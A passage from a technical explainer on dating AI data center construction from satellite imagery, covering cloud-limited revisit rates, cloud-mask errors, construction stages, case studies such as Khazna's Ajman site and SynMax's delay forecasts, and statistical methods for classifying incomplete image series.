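*A Global Analysis of Sentinel-2A, Sentinel-2B and Landsat-8 Data Revisit Intervals* (Li and Roy, 2017) cites a study of the contiguous United States in which cloud hid 36 percent of a year's Landsat 8 observations and thin, high cirrus cloud affected another 7 percent. With the remaining 57 percent as p, one satellite passing every 10 days would get a clear view about every 18 days on average, which is within the range that Sudmanns and colleagues found for North America. Two satellites would get one about every 9 days. Li and Roy also list Southeast Asia among the places with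 very persistent cloud, so an analyst watching Johor should expect much longer gaps than one watching Texas.

Cloudy seasons also differ by region. In the 2017 records, India was cloudy in summer and clear in winter, the main cloud belt over Africa moved with the seasons, and Europe was cloudiest in autumn. For a particular site, the local record is a better guide. *Global overview of usable Landsat and Sentinel-2 data for 1982–2023* (Lewińska, Ernst and colleagues, 2024) provides a day-by-day record of whether a usable observation existed at 475,150 points on land. The points are 0.18 degrees apart, about 20 kilometers at the equator, and a free web tool lets users select any months. An analyst can find the point nearest to a site in Johor, count the usable days in each of the past few rainy seasons and plan with the lowest count.

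Sudmanns and colleagues also found that more frequent passes over a region did not necessarily produce more frequent clear images. In 2017 Sentinel-2 covered mainland Europe about twice as often as most of the world, but did not get correspondingly more clear scenes there. The formula r/p shows how this can happen, since a 5-day revisit with a p of 0.20 gives the same 25-day interval as a 10-day revisit with a p of 0.40. The finding compares different regions, so it does not mean that extra passes over one cloudy site are worthless.

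### Cloud masks and their errors

Thousands of images are too many to check for cloud by eye, so software does it. A *cloud mask* is a map that marks which pixels of an image are cloud or cloud shadow and must be ignored. The basic mask that ESA supplies with Sentinel-2 images compares the brightness of each pixel with fixed limits in three bands, one blue and two infrared. One of the infrared bands, near 1.38 micrometers, is used to detect cirrus. Water vapor low in the atmosphere absorbs light of that wavelength, so the ground normally looks black and only high cloud shows up. Over high, dry land there is too little vapor to hide the ground, and the mask can mistake it for cloud. Sudmanns and colleagues show a Himalayan scene with almost no cloud that ESA's mask rated about 90 percent cloudy.

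A cloud mask can miss cloud (*omission*) or mark clear ground as cloud (*commission*). Lewińska and colleagues collected published error rates and report that, typically, ESA's basic mask misses 50 percent of cloud and 63 percent of what it marks as cloud is something else. A newer Sentinel-2 product, which gives each pixel a probability of being cloud, has much lower error rates of 3 to 24 percent for omission and 1 to 14 percent for commission. The masks supplied with Landsat images have omission rates of 1 to 41 percent, depending on the satellite.

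Three other widely used programs labeled between 89 and 92 percent of pixels correctly in a comparison cited by Götz, Wessel and colleagues (2025) in *Ordinal METAR Cloud Cover Classification in Sentinel-2 Satellite Data*. But errors are more common over some surfaces than others. Götz and colleagues list misreading bright surfaces as a weakness of Fmask, one of the three. Lewińska and colleagues warn that several steps in their own procedure, including the 40-meter safety margin they drew around every cloud, are more likely to mark built-up areas as cloud.

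This fault matters for monitoring data centers because a new data hall is a large, pale, flat surface. The mask lets clear images through while the site is bare soil, but once the roof is on, it may mark the hall as cloud and discard the images that show the change. Some programs compare images from several dates and treat sudden brightening as a sign of cloud, so they could also mark a new white roof as cloud. An analyst who trusted such a mask might conclude that work had stalled just as the building was finished.

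Even if its errors were random, a mask that discarded one good image in five would lower p from 0.33 to about 0.26. The mean clear-view interval would grow from 15 to 19 days, and the mean date bracket from 25 to 33 days.

Missed cloud and haze cause false detections of change. Haze reduces the contrast between a roof and the surrounding soil. A small cloud over a cleared field can look like a new roof, and its shadow can look like a pond or fresh asphalt. If a mask lets through one cloudy image in ten, then at p = 0.33 about 17 percent of the images the analyst accepts would be cloudy. The usual protection is to wait for the next clear image before reporting a change, since a real roof will still be there.

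For a single site, the best approach is to look at every image, including those the cloud mask rejected. Sentinel-2 produces about 73 images a year of a place it visits every five days, and a person can go through them in an hour or two. Comparing each one with a recent clear image helps. *TIRAuxCloud* (Apostolakis, Botsos and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a collection of images for training cloud-detection software, pairing every cloudy Landsat scene with a clear one of the same place, usually taken within 30 days.

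They also describe a larger collection for *cloud removal*, in which software replaces the cloudy parts of an image with a prediction of what lies underneath. These predictions are not evidence of construction, even when they look convincing. If a hall went up under the cloud, the software may well fill the gap with the empty field from the last clear image.

Monitoring wide areas requires automatic cloud masks. *Smartflow* (McVicar, Avant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for the satellite company BlackSky that uses masks to drop very cloudy images from Sentinel-2, Landsat and two commercial fleets. The system then searches sequences of ten images for heavy construction. The paper's examples, from Florida and New Zealand, follow sites from land clearing onward. It gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell how many sites the system misses because of the masks.

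### Using partly clear scenes

The easiest remedy is to stop rejecting images based on the catalog's cloud figure. That figure describes a whole scene, and a data center takes up a tiny part of it. At 3.5 square kilometers, the Abilene site covers about 0.035 percent of a Sentinel-2 tile, so a tile that is 60 percent cloud may still show the whole site.

*Can time-series of Landsat data be used to map the onset of growth at 78°N (central Svalbard)?* shows how many usable images a strict cloud filter can exclude. The researchers had 117 Landsat 8 images from the summer of 2014. They discarded the cloudiest using the catalog's cloud cover figures, inspected the rest by eye, and found 17 with any clear ground over their study area. The catalog listed those 17 at 11 to 80 percent cloud, so the 10 percent limit that Sudmanns and colleagues used would have excluded all of them. The 17 images were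 7.4 days apart on average, which is frequent enough for most construction monitoring.

Two partly clear images can also cover a site between them, if one shows the eastern halls and the other, taken a week later, shows the western ones. This takes longer and adds some risk of error, since thin haze and shadow are common near the edges of clouds. The analyst should record which part of the site each image showed, or a later reader may take "no change" to include halls that were under cloud.

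### Adding optical satellites

Combining satellites that provide free images shortens the gaps between passes. Li and Roy calculated the orbits for a full year, ignoring cloud. The two Sentinel-2 satellites had a median average revisit of 3.7 days, shorter than the nominal 5 because neighboring tracks overlap away from the equator. Adding Landsat 8 reduced this to 2.9 days, and Li and Chen got 2.3 days by also adding Landsat 9. At that rate, there are 13 passes in 30 days. If the passes are independent, the chance of a clear view at p = 0.10 rises from 47 to 75 percent.

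Li and Roy found that, at a typical place, two of the three satellites (Landsat 8 and the Sentinel-2 pair) sometimes pass within about 14 minutes of each other, so the second image shows nearly the same clouds as the first. Adding Landsat 8 to the Sentinel-2 pair also didn't shorten the longest gap between passes, which stayed at about 7 days.

Persistent cloud limits the benefit of extra passes even when they are evenly spaced. Suppose the chance that a site is still cloudy t days after a cloudy pass is

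0.67 + 0.33 × 0.39^(t/5)

This gives 80 percent after 5 days, as in the earlier example, and a higher figure after shorter gaps, because the weather has had less time to change. After a long gap, the figure settles at the average of 67 percent.

| Passes in 30 days | Clear view, independent passes | Clear view, persistent cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (every 5 days) | 91% | 78% |
| 12 (every 2.5 days) | 99% | 84% |
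| 30 (daily) | Over 99.9% | 87% |

With persistent cloud, five times as many passes raise the chance of a clear image by only 9 percentage points. A real site may have shorter cloudy spells than this example and gain more from extra passes, but an analyst who treats a daily satellite's passes as independent will be far too confident.

Li and Roy also noted in 2017 that Landsat and Sentinel-2 images could be misaligned by 38 meters, more than the width of a Landsat pixel. Comparing the two without aligning them first could make a building seem to grow or move.

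Commercial fleets pass more often and have smaller pixels. Planet says its fleet of more than 180 small satellites photographs the globe almost daily. However, Roy, Huang and colleagues (2021) found in *A global analysis of the temporal availability of PlanetScope* that the interval between passes varies in complicated ways with place and time. Planet's satellites cross the equator between 9:30 and 11:30 a.m., close to the times of Landsat and Sentinel-2, so a site with regular morning fog is a bad target for all of them.

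BlackSky claims it can image a site up to 15 times a day between dawn and dusk. That should help under scattered cloud, when a break may pass over the site within an hour or two, but a solid overcast will probably block all 15 images.

### Ordering a new image

Tasking lets an analyst request an image at a particular stage of construction and at a resolution that shows the cooling units. The image still depends on clear sky, and the terms of sale determine whether the buyer pays for cloudy attempts. If the buyer pays for every attempt, the expected cost per usable image is the price divided by p, the probability that an attempt produces a usable image. At an assumed $1,000 per attempt, that is about $3,000 at p = 0.33 and $10,000 at p = 0.10. If the seller guarantees a maximum cloud cover and keeps trying until an image meets it, the buyer pays once but may wait for months.

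A limit on cloud cover applies to the whole scene, so the site itself can still be hidden. UP42, which resells satellite images, lists one Planet product with scenes of 5 by 5 kilometers and a 15 percent cloud limit that the buyer cannot change. That limit allows up to 3.75 square kilometers of cloud, enough to cover the whole Abilene site. A buyer should ask for a limit on cloud over the site itself, if the seller offers one.

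Archive images are much cheaper, but they exist only where someone has already ordered or collected them. *Coverage Biases in High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Musienko, Jacquet and colleagues, 2025) compared how often commercial satellites could photograph different places with what the archives held for 2017 to 2023. Poorer and less populated areas had fewer images, partly because operators resell images that earlier customers ordered. A data center built on empty land may therefore have no sharp image from before construction. Bracketing the date of a change requires images from before and after it, so an analyst who expects a site to matter should order the first image early, in the clear season if there is one.

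### What radar adds

Radar satellites can collect a usable image on nearly every pass, regardless of cloud cover. With p close to 1, the mean date bracket shrinks to the revisit interval, which is 6 days for the Sentinel-1 pair. Free optical images at p = 0.10 give a bracket of 95 days. In a rainy season, radar can therefore date a change many times more precisely, if the change is visible to radar.

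A radar satellite sends pulses toward the ground at an angle. The corner where a new wall meets the ground shows up as a bright line because the pulse bounces off the ground onto the wall and then back to the satellite. Steel columns and beams form many such corners, so a frame going up on an empty plot appears as a cluster of bright points. Cleared land usually looks darker than before, because trees and crops scatter some of the pulse back to the satellite, while smooth bare soil, like pavement, returns less of it.

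The analyst compares images taken from the same track, because a wall that faces the satellite on one track may face away from it on another. Several images from before and after the change also help, since radar images are grainy and a single bright pixel means little. Rain can mislead, because wet or freshly dug soil sends back more of the pulse than dry, smooth soil. A flat metal roof reflects the pulse away, so a finished hall may look darker than the open frame did a month earlier.

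Radar can't record color, penetrate a metal roof, or show whether a chiller is running. The free Sentinel-1 images are also coarse, with pixels of 5 by 20 meters. A hall of 100 by 300 meters covers about 300 pixels, enough to follow its walls, but a chiller 12 meters long and 2.5 wide fills less than a third of one. Commercial radar with 25-centimeter pixels can show rows of equipment, but stray reflections between metal boxes make counting fans risky.

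Radar and optical images work best together. Sentinel-1 radar images can show that something large and upright appeared in a certain week, and a single clear optical image, even one taken two months later, can show whether it is a data hall or a warehouse. The main drawback is that radar images take skill to read.

### Which events a gap can hide

A gap between images matters less when an event lasts a long time or leaves visible traces. Large AI data centers take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation, according to Epoch AI figures reported by the property news site GlobeSt. If an event can only be dated to within a 25-day window, that window is about 7 percent of a one-year project and 2 percent of a 3.6-year one. Most stages of construction also leave lasting traces, so an analyst who has no images of a roof being built can still see the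 finished roof in later ones.

Changes in how the site is used can take only hours or days, and optical images may never show them. If each Sentinel-2 pass has a 33% chance of being clear (p = 0.33), a one-day event has about a 1 in 15 chance of coinciding with a clear pass. Thermal images can help detect power-up, but cloud blocks them too.

The table assumes an average of 15 days between clear views. Epoch AI's figures cover whole projects, so the durations of single events are rough planning assumptions.

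| Event | Assumed duration | Clear views while it lasts | Effect of a gap of several weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | 1 to 3 months | 2 to 6 | Small: the bare ground stays visible |
| Roofing one hall | 2 to 6 weeks | 1 to 3 | The work may go unseen, but the roof remains; its date is uncertain by weeks |
| Chiller installation | 1 to 4 months | 2 to 8 | Small, but Sentinel-2 is too coarse to show the units, so the analyst has to order sharper images |
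| Power-up of one hall | Hours to days | 0.3 at most | Large: the moment passes unseen, and only later heat may reveal it |
| Start of a training run | Minutes to hours | Almost none | Total: nothing changes outdoors that an optical or radar image would show |

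## Reading construction progress

Builders put up a data hall in a fairly regular order, so one clear image usually shows roughly how far construction has progressed. The Federation of American Scientists divides the work into eight stages. The pixel sizes below are working estimates based on the size of the features an analyst has to make out at each stage.

| Stage | What appears from above | Pixel size needed |
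|---|---|---|
| 1. Site clearing | Bare soil, vehicle tracks, fenced yards | 10 m |
| 2. Hall planning | A perimeter, level rectangles of ground, first roads | 10 m for the outline, 1 m for the details |
| 3. Foundations | Dark lining and pale concrete filling the outline of the hall | 3 m to follow, 50 cm to identify the layers |
| 4. Steel framing | A grid of thin lines with shadows | 50 cm |
| 5. Roofing | A pale surface spreading along the hall | 10 m for a large hall |
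| 6. Cladding | Walls closing the sides | 50 cm, in a slanted view |
| 7. Cooling and substations | Rows of boxes with fans, transformers, steel gantries | 50 cm to recognize, 30 cm to count fans |
| 8. Commissioning | Almost nothing new, except heat | 3.5 m thermal |

Buildings on one campus can be at different stages of construction, and so can the two ends of a long hall. The analyst should therefore record a stage for each building, or part of one, rather than one for the whole site.

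### Where each stage misleads

Bare soil doesn't show what the owner plans to build, or how soon. The owner may clear a large plot and build on only one corner. While the halls are still being planned, a dark line in a coarse image can be a trench, a new road or damp soil.

A fresh concrete slab is flat and pale, so at 10 meters per pixel it can look like a roof. Shadows help tell the two apart. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a 12-meter wall casts a shadow about 21 meters long, or two Sentinel-2 pixels, while a slab casts almost none. In sharper images, shadows also distinguish a standing frame from beams stacked on the ground. An analyst can miss the framing stage if the builders use prefabricated parts and finish the frame between two clear images.

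A finished roof can make a building look nearly ready when months of work remain. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, describe a New Jersey campus that the developer DataOne is building for the cloud company Nebius. In March 2025, DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months. The shell went up quickly, but the electrical and cooling equipment took far longer. In September, an executive said delivery was imminent, but satellite images showed chillers for only 25 megawatts going onto the roof. Workers were still installing the second batch on December 15. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the building was complete in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months, which they still consider fast.

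Cladding is hard to see from directly overhead because the roof hides the walls, so an analyst may record a hall as closed when its sides are still open. At the equipment stage, the first chillers may be only some of those planned, and a substation next to the hall may serve someone else. At the Ajman site in the United Arab Emirates, a utility's power station stood beside the plot before the data center went up.

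Commissioning, the testing of equipment before a building opens, leaves few outward signs, so an analyst can mistake a fully equipped building for a running one. SynMax, which sells satellite analysis of energy projects, flew a thermal camera on a drone over a 50-megawatt building at the Nebius campus. The reported startup date was October 2025. The cooling units across the roof were all cold, and SynMax concluded that the building was not yet operating. Knuhtsen and colleagues had treated installed chillers at the same campus as a sign that the first 25 megawatts had been delivered, which shows how much that inference can depend on the type of image.

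### Ajman, image by image

Khazna Data Centers announced the Ajman project in October 2024, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each and a footprint of 100,000 square meters. The Federation of American Scientists followed it through eight free images. Two came from Sentinel-2 and have 10-meter pixels. The other six came from Google Earth and are much sharper, though Google does not display their exact resolution.

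| Date | Image | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Sharper | Two fenced construction yards and temporary white storage units |
| October 14, 2024 | Free, 10 m | The perimeter of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground |
| November 16, 2024 | Sharper | The dark line is a road in the early stages of paving |
| April 3, 2025 | Sharper | Partly laid foundations, with bare ground at the eastern end |
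| May 28, 2025 | Sharper | A dark foundation layer with paler material, probably concrete slabs, on top |
| June 10, 2025 | Sharper | The same layers, with further progress |
| August 22, 2025 | Sharper | Thin metal supports nearing completion, but exposed foundation at the eastern end |
| November 13, 2025 | Free, 10 m | Significant progress on the roof |

Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this. At 10 meters per pixel, the analyst could tell that work had begun but not what the workers were building. The analyst needed a sharper image from a month later to identify a dark line in the first image as a road.

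The builders laid the first foundations during the 138 days between November 16, 2024 and April 3, 2025, a period with no sharp images. The gap between the first two sharp images was longer, at 197 days, but it included a Sentinel-2 image, and less was happening on the site then.

Free Sentinel-2 images could probably have narrowed the 138-day gap. At the 2017 rate for the Near East, an analyst could expect about ten clear scenes in that time. The announced footprint covers 1,000 Sentinel-2 pixels, so a dark lining spreading across much of it should have been visible. The federation's published series includes no image from those months.

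### Was the steel finished in April 2025?

On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. The federation considers this inaccurate, partly because the April 3 image shows unfinished foundations. The image makes the claim hard to believe, since the builders would have had to finish the foundations and put up the remaining steel in 18 days, but it cannot show what stood there on April 21.

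The images of May 28 and June 10 are a better test, because builders don't normally take down a frame they have just put up. If the frame was incomplete on May 28, it was almost certainly incomplete 37 days earlier. The federation concluded from the later images that the metal supports were only nearing completion around August, which is strong evidence that the frame was not finished in April.

However, this assumes that "steel structures" meant the frame of the whole main building. The federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else, such as one section of the building, steel not yet erected, or reinforcement in the foundations. In the same update, Khazna gave a completion date for an "initial project phase," so the claim may have covered only part of the building. The images contradict the ordinary reading of the announcement, but they can't show whether Khazna meant to mislead.

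A careful write-up would give the dates of the images and keep the disputed wording separate:

- Foundation work began between November 16, 2024 and April 3, 2025, a date bracket of 138 days with a sharp image at each end.
- The frame of the whole building was incomplete on June 10, 2025 and probably still incomplete on August 22. No image in the series establishes when the builders finished it.
- If Khazna meant that frame, its announcement was at least 50 days early, and probably more than 120.

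The entry for the frame has a start date but no end date. Roofing had advanced by November 13, but a 10-meter image can't show whether the last steel at the eastern end was in place. "Completed around August 2025" would be more precise than the images support. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own construction start dates, because high-resolution images are sporadic.

The images provide stronger evidence about the opening date. In October 2024, Khazna said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. On August 22, with 39 days of that quarter left, part of the main building was still bare foundation, so the complete facility could not have opened on time. Khazna had already moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026. Its first announcement also promised completion within 15 months, which would be January 2026 if counted from October 2024. Khazna was therefore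 either counting from an earlier start or using "operational" and "completed" for different milestones.

### What an open site reveals

Once a hall has a roof, images no longer show the layout of its floor. The federation suggests that earlier images of the foundations could show where the rows of racks will go, and that the number of rows could help estimate the hall's capacity. It does not attempt this count at Ajman.

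An analyst can look for internal walls, pipe channels, bases for heavy equipment and the spacing of the columns. The frame may show whether the hall will have more than one story. A trench from a substation to the hall would help show whether the two are connected, since the finished cables may run underground.

At Ajman, a floor divided into 20 similar halls would support Khazna's description of the layout but would not confirm the 100-megawatt capacity. If all its capacity went to racks, a 5-megawatt hall could supply 50 racks at 100 kilowatts each or 500 ordinary racks at 10 kilowatts each. The racks arrive after the roof closes, and the owner can change the plan in the meantime.

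The floor is also visible only briefly before the roof covers it. At Ajman, the image showing partly laid foundations and the one showing an advancing roof were taken 224 days apart. Capacity estimates depend mainly on counting cooling units, which arrive later, but one sharp image at the foundation stage can still be worth buying.

### Telling a halt from a missing image

A project's recorded stage can stay the same because work has stopped or because nobody has had a clear view of the site, and these cases need different entries. Epoch AI reports that construction of the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin paused in January 2025, and takes this as a sign that the phase will finish later than planned. To confirm such a pause from images, an analyst needs at least two clear views, taken far enough apart in time that normal work would have visibly changed the site.

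Suppose the last image with new work at a site like this one dates from January, and the analyst tries again in March and May:

| March image | May image | What the analyst can report |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, no change | Clear, no change | No visible progress from January to May |
| Cloudy | Clear, no change | No lasting visible progress from January to May |
| Clear, no change | Cloudy | No visible progress from January to March; unknown since |
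| Cloudy | Cloudy | Last seen in January; unknown since |

In Wisconsin, snow can hide bare soil and low foundations, as cloud can. An image of a snow-covered site in February is therefore closer to a missing image than to evidence that construction has stopped. The entry should also give the date of the latest clear image, so that readers don't mistake an old pause for a current one.

Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) uses a longer series of images to show a stalled project in Amarillo, Texas, where Fermi America plans a campus of up to 17 gigawatts. Workers began clearing land in October 2025. In February 2026 the company said it had paused construction while waiting for an air permit, and on February 25 it announced that it had the permit. In April the site looked essentially the same as in February. The images support the company's account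 of a pause, but they also show that no major work had followed the permit by April.

Comparing a site with others helps analysts judge how long a lack of visible progress must last to be unusual. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe finished its first building shell and was roofing the second within six months of starting construction. This comparison works best while builders are still laying foundations, framing and roofing. Once a hall is enclosed, most of the work moves indoors, so several identical images may not indicate that work has stalled.

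### How many projects are late

SynMax reads hundreds of sites this way. On April 16, 2026, the *Financial Times* published SynMax's finding that almost 40 percent of American data center projects due that year were at risk of delay, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that large projects for Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were likely to miss their dates by more than three months.

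A Greek account of the article, in.gr's *Οι καθυστερήσεις στα data centers μπλοκάρουν την επέκταση της AI* (2026), describes the method. SynMax followed construction from land clearing to foundation work and compared it with benchmarks from IIR Energy, a research firm that tracks public statements and permits and interviews people on site. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* adds that the company dates two events, the clearing of the land and the appearance of the first structure. It then uses the build times of earlier projects to estimate when the new one will open. The post gives these examples, as of April 23, 2026:

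| Unit | Land clearing | First structure | Proposed opening | SynMax's median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC01 | September 3, 2025 | March 3, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | April 20, 2027 |
| CLT04 | March 13, 2026 | None yet | June 30, 2026 | December 12, 2027 |
| CMH-02-1 | July 12, 2025 | November 13, 2025 | June 30, 2026 | December 31, 2026 |
| CMH-02-2 | February 21, 2026 | March 24, 2026 | December 31, 2027 | May 11, 2027 |

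All the delays in this table are forecasts, since none of the proposed dates had passed. The evidence of a delay is very strong for CLT04, which had no structure 68 days before its proposed opening. The six-month delay forecast for CMH-02-1 depends much more on SynMax's model. CMH-02-2 appeared to be running ahead of schedule.

Whether a project counts as delayed also depends on which opening date the analyst uses. Companies sometimes move the date they first announced, so SynMax tracks both the original and the current one. A project can therefore be late against its original date but on time against its current one. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) defines delay as the difference between actual construction progress and the opening date in a company's earnings guidance or in IIR Energy's records.

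Vantage Data Centers is building a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas, for Oracle, which will supply computing to OpenAI. Vantage planned to deliver the first of ten buildings in the second half of 2026. SynMax's *Data Center Expansion in Focus* reports no land clearing there on August 9, 2025. By early April 2026, builders had cleared land for six buildings, but only one showed signs of construction. SynMax estimated that the first building could be delivered in December 2026 at the earliest and considered 2027 more realistic.

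December would still be on time. Two rough checks give a similar range. If clearing began just after the August image and the first building took 15 months, like the first phase at Abilene, it would be ready in November 2026. If it took 18 months, SynMax's median from clearing to completion, it would be ready in February 2027. Tom's Hardware says the entire campus is due in the second half of 2026, which makes the delay look much larger. OpenAI and Oracle told the *Financial Times* that their projects were on schedule.

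SynMax has a commercial interest in these findings. In its post about the article, it says its clients already had the information and invites readers to request a demonstration. Its business partner IIR Energy supplies many of the dates used to define a delay, and Industrial Info Resources and SynMax now sell a joint service that monitors more than 680 data center locations each week. This doesn't make the estimates wrong, and the companies that deny delays have their own investors and customers to reassure. Comparing SynMax's past estimates with actual opening dates would test its accuracy better than relying on either side's statements.

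The share of late projects also depends on which announced projects are included. Sightline Climate, another data firm, estimated that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could face delays, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that the American version of this estimate gives too much weight to speculative projects that were never going to open in 2026. One developer had announced a 5-gigawatt campus with 300 megawatts due that year, but satellite images showed no physical progress.

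Their criticism concerns Sightline, and their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells a competing tracker. But the same problem could affect SynMax's figure. If 40 of 100 projects are late and 20 of those were never credible, removing them lowers the late share from 40 to 25 percent.

Later figures rely on a simpler observation, whether the land has been cleared. According to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*, IIR Energy expected about 37 gigawatts of American capacity to open in 2027, but about 20 gigawatts of that was still on uncleared land on August 4, 2026. SynMax's forecast was lower, in the low 20s of gigawatts. Because only about 17 gigawatts had begun, even SynMax's forecast requires some projects to go from uncleared land to completion in less than 17 months, slightly faster than the median.

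## Classifying an incomplete series of images

One person can track a single campus by looking at every image and recording the construction stage of each building. Tracking hundreds of sites requires software, which has to assign a stage even to dates when the only image was hazy or there was no image. Labeling each image separately isn't enough, because errors then produce impossible histories, such as a roof in May, bare foundations in June and a roof again in July.

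A good program gives the probability of each stage on each date and a range of dates for each change. Its estimates should become less certain when no new images are available. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle gaps in the images.

### Merging dates into a composite

The simplest method merges all the images from a month, quarter or year into one *composite*. The software discards the pixels that the cloud mask rejects, aligns the images and takes the median of the remaining values at each pixel. A cloud that the mask missed is usually much brighter than the ground, so its value falls at the high end and barely affects the median. The result is a clean image that people and programs can read easily.

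The median also removes real changes that come late in the period. Suppose a pixel has seven usable values in a year, and that bare ground reflects 20 percent of red light and a new roof reflects 50 percent. If the roof goes on after the fourth image, the values are 20, 20, 20, 20, 50, 50 and 50. The median is 20, so the composite shows bare ground even though the year ended with a roof. An average would give 33 percent, which matches neither surface. If the roof goes on one image earlier, the median is 50 and the composite shows a roof for the whole year.

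Shorter periods reduce this error but leave fewer values to merge. If a third of Sentinel-2 passes are clear, a month has two clear images on average. The median of two values is their mean, so one missed cloud distorts the pixel's value. Cloud also covers different parts of a site on different days, so neighboring pixels can come from different dates, and the merged image may show one end of a hall as it was a month before the other.

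*Global Renewables Watch* dated solar farms and wind turbines from 27 quarterly mosaics, which Planet makes by prioritizing the best scenes of each quarter. The construction date is the first quarter in which the detection model marks at least 10 percent of the installation's area. An analyst could use the same rule to date the start of roofing on a data hall, by finding the first quarter in which the roof covers a tenth of its final outline. The dates would be coarse, since scenes in successive quarterly mosaics can be almost six months apart.

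A rule that dates the start of construction from the first positive result can be wrong because of a single error. If a model wrongly marks empty ground as construction in 2 percent of quarters, and a site has 20 quarters of empty ground before construction, the chance of at least one false positive is 33 percent. Requiring two positive quarters in a row would remove most of these errors but delay the alert.

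The developers checked their map against national capacity figures for 2023 from the International Renewable Energy Agency. The two sets of figures were closely correlated, with an r² of 0.96 for solar and 0.93 for onshore wind, where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. The map's solar total was still 574.5 gigawatts too low, which is possible because r² doesn't penalize a consistent undercount. The comparison is an even weaker test of the construction dates, because moving a solar farm's date by a year, such as from 2020 to 2021, would change its country's 2023 total only slightly.

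### Detecting a break in a seasonal curve

A field is green in summer and brown in winter, so comparing a July image with a January one can suggest that someone has cleared land when nobody has. Break detection avoids this by learning the normal yearly cycle first. The usual measure of greenness is the *normalized difference vegetation index*, or NDVI, which compares near-infrared with red light:

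NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

It is near 0 for soil and concrete and approaches 0.9 for dense vegetation. The software fits a curve to the clear images from the first few years:

expected NDVI on day t = a + b cos(2πt/365) + c sin(2πt/365)

Here a is the yearly average, and b and c set the size and timing of the seasonal swing. The software compares each new clear image with the curve's value for that date and reports a break when several images in a row fall well outside the usual scatter. The images don't have to be evenly spaced, so the software can skip cloudy dates.

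Suppose the curve for a field gives an NDVI of 0.70 in July and 0.30 in January, with a typical scatter of 0.05. Cleared soil has an NDVI of about 0.15. Clearing the field in July would therefore lower its NDVI by 11 times the scatter, which is easy to detect, but in January the drop would be only 3 times the scatter, so land cleared in winter may go unnoticed until spring.

Waiting for three low images in a row protects against a missed cloud but delays the alert. If clear images come exactly 15 days apart, the first comes on average 7.5 days after the land is cleared and the third comes 30 days after the first, so the alert arrives on average a little over five weeks after the land is cleared. The program can still date the break to the first of the three images.

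This method works best for detecting when green land is first cleared. A break doesn't identify the construction stage, and a flood or a change of crop can also cause one. Once the field is gone, there is no stable cycle to compare new images with, and the frame and roof may go up before the software can fit another curve. A jump in brightness may show when a pale roof was added, but a concrete slab can cause the same jump.

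Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, combined yearly composites with break detection at 42 American data centers, chosen for their high estimated electricity use. He worked in four steps:

1. He traced the footprint of each data center by hand.
2. For each year from 2017 to 2026, he made a median composite of Sentinel-2 images from around the month when the area is usually greenest.
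3. He subtracted the NDVI of the land more than 3 kilometers away from that of the footprint, so that a drought affecting the whole area would mostly cancel out.
4. He took the mean and standard deviation of this difference for 2017 to 2019, and recorded a break in the first later year that fell more than three standard deviations below the mean.

Nineteen of the 42 sites had a detectable break. The breaks dated from 2020 to 2025 and peaked in 2023. Fourteen of the sites lost at least 0.15 in NDVI, with a median loss of 0.35. At Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, built on farmland, the footprint's NDVI stayed within about 0.15 of its surroundings through 2023. Construction began in 2024, and the footprint's NDVI was 0.43 below its surroundings in 2025 and 0.53 below in 2026.

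The other 23 sites showed no break. Janosov attributes this to construction before 2017 or to land that was already bare or built on. Developed land was the main land cover at 17 of the 42 sites in 2018, so a program that looks for lost vegetation will miss many projects even with good images.

If the noise follows a normal distribution, the rule for declaring a break has about a 6 percent chance of producing a false break in each year after a three-year baseline. The chance is this high because a standard deviation estimated from three values is often much too small. If the true standard deviation were known, a value would fall more than three standard deviations below the mean only about once in 740 years. Janosov describes the rule as a first pass and confirmed the detections by eye, which should have removed many false ones.

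The study did not compare the break years with independent construction dates, so the 19 sites are a count of detections, with no rate of missed or misdated projects. Even correct dates would be coarse. If a builder clears land just after the greenest month of 2024, the composites won't show it until 2025.

### Joining the labels with a hidden Markov model

A *hidden Markov model* combines what each image seems to show with what is known about the order and pace of construction. The true stage is "hidden" because the images give only imperfect evidence of it. "Markov" means that the chance of moving to the next stage depends only on the current stage. The model has three parts:

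- **Ordered stages.** A hall goes from foundations to framing to roofing and so on, and never backward.
- **Transition chances.** These grow with the time since the last image. If a stage lasts m days on average, the chance that it ends within t days is 1 − e^(−t/m).
- **Likelihoods.** For each stage, the model needs the chance of getting an image like the one observed. These chances come from labeled test images. If a classifier reports a roof in 60 percent of hazy images of roofed halls and in 20 percent of hazy images of halls without one, its report is three times likelier with a roof than without.

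At each new date, the program makes two calculations. It first moves the old probabilities forward in time, and then adjusts them for the new image:

before the image: qⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢ Tᵢⱼ(t)

after the image: new pⱼ = qⱼLⱼ / Σₖ qₖLₖ

Here pᵢ is the previous probability of stage i, Tᵢⱼ(t) is the chance of going from stage i to stage j in t days, and Lⱼ is the likelihood of the image at stage j. The division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

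### One update, step by step

Suppose a clear image shows a bare steel frame, and roofing follows after 60 days on average. Thirty days later, before the analyst looks at a new image, the chance that roofing has begun is

1 − e^(−30/60) = 0.39

The new image is hazy, but it is three times likelier with a roof than without. The updated chance is

(0.39 × 3) / (0.39 × 3 + 0.61 × 1) = 0.66

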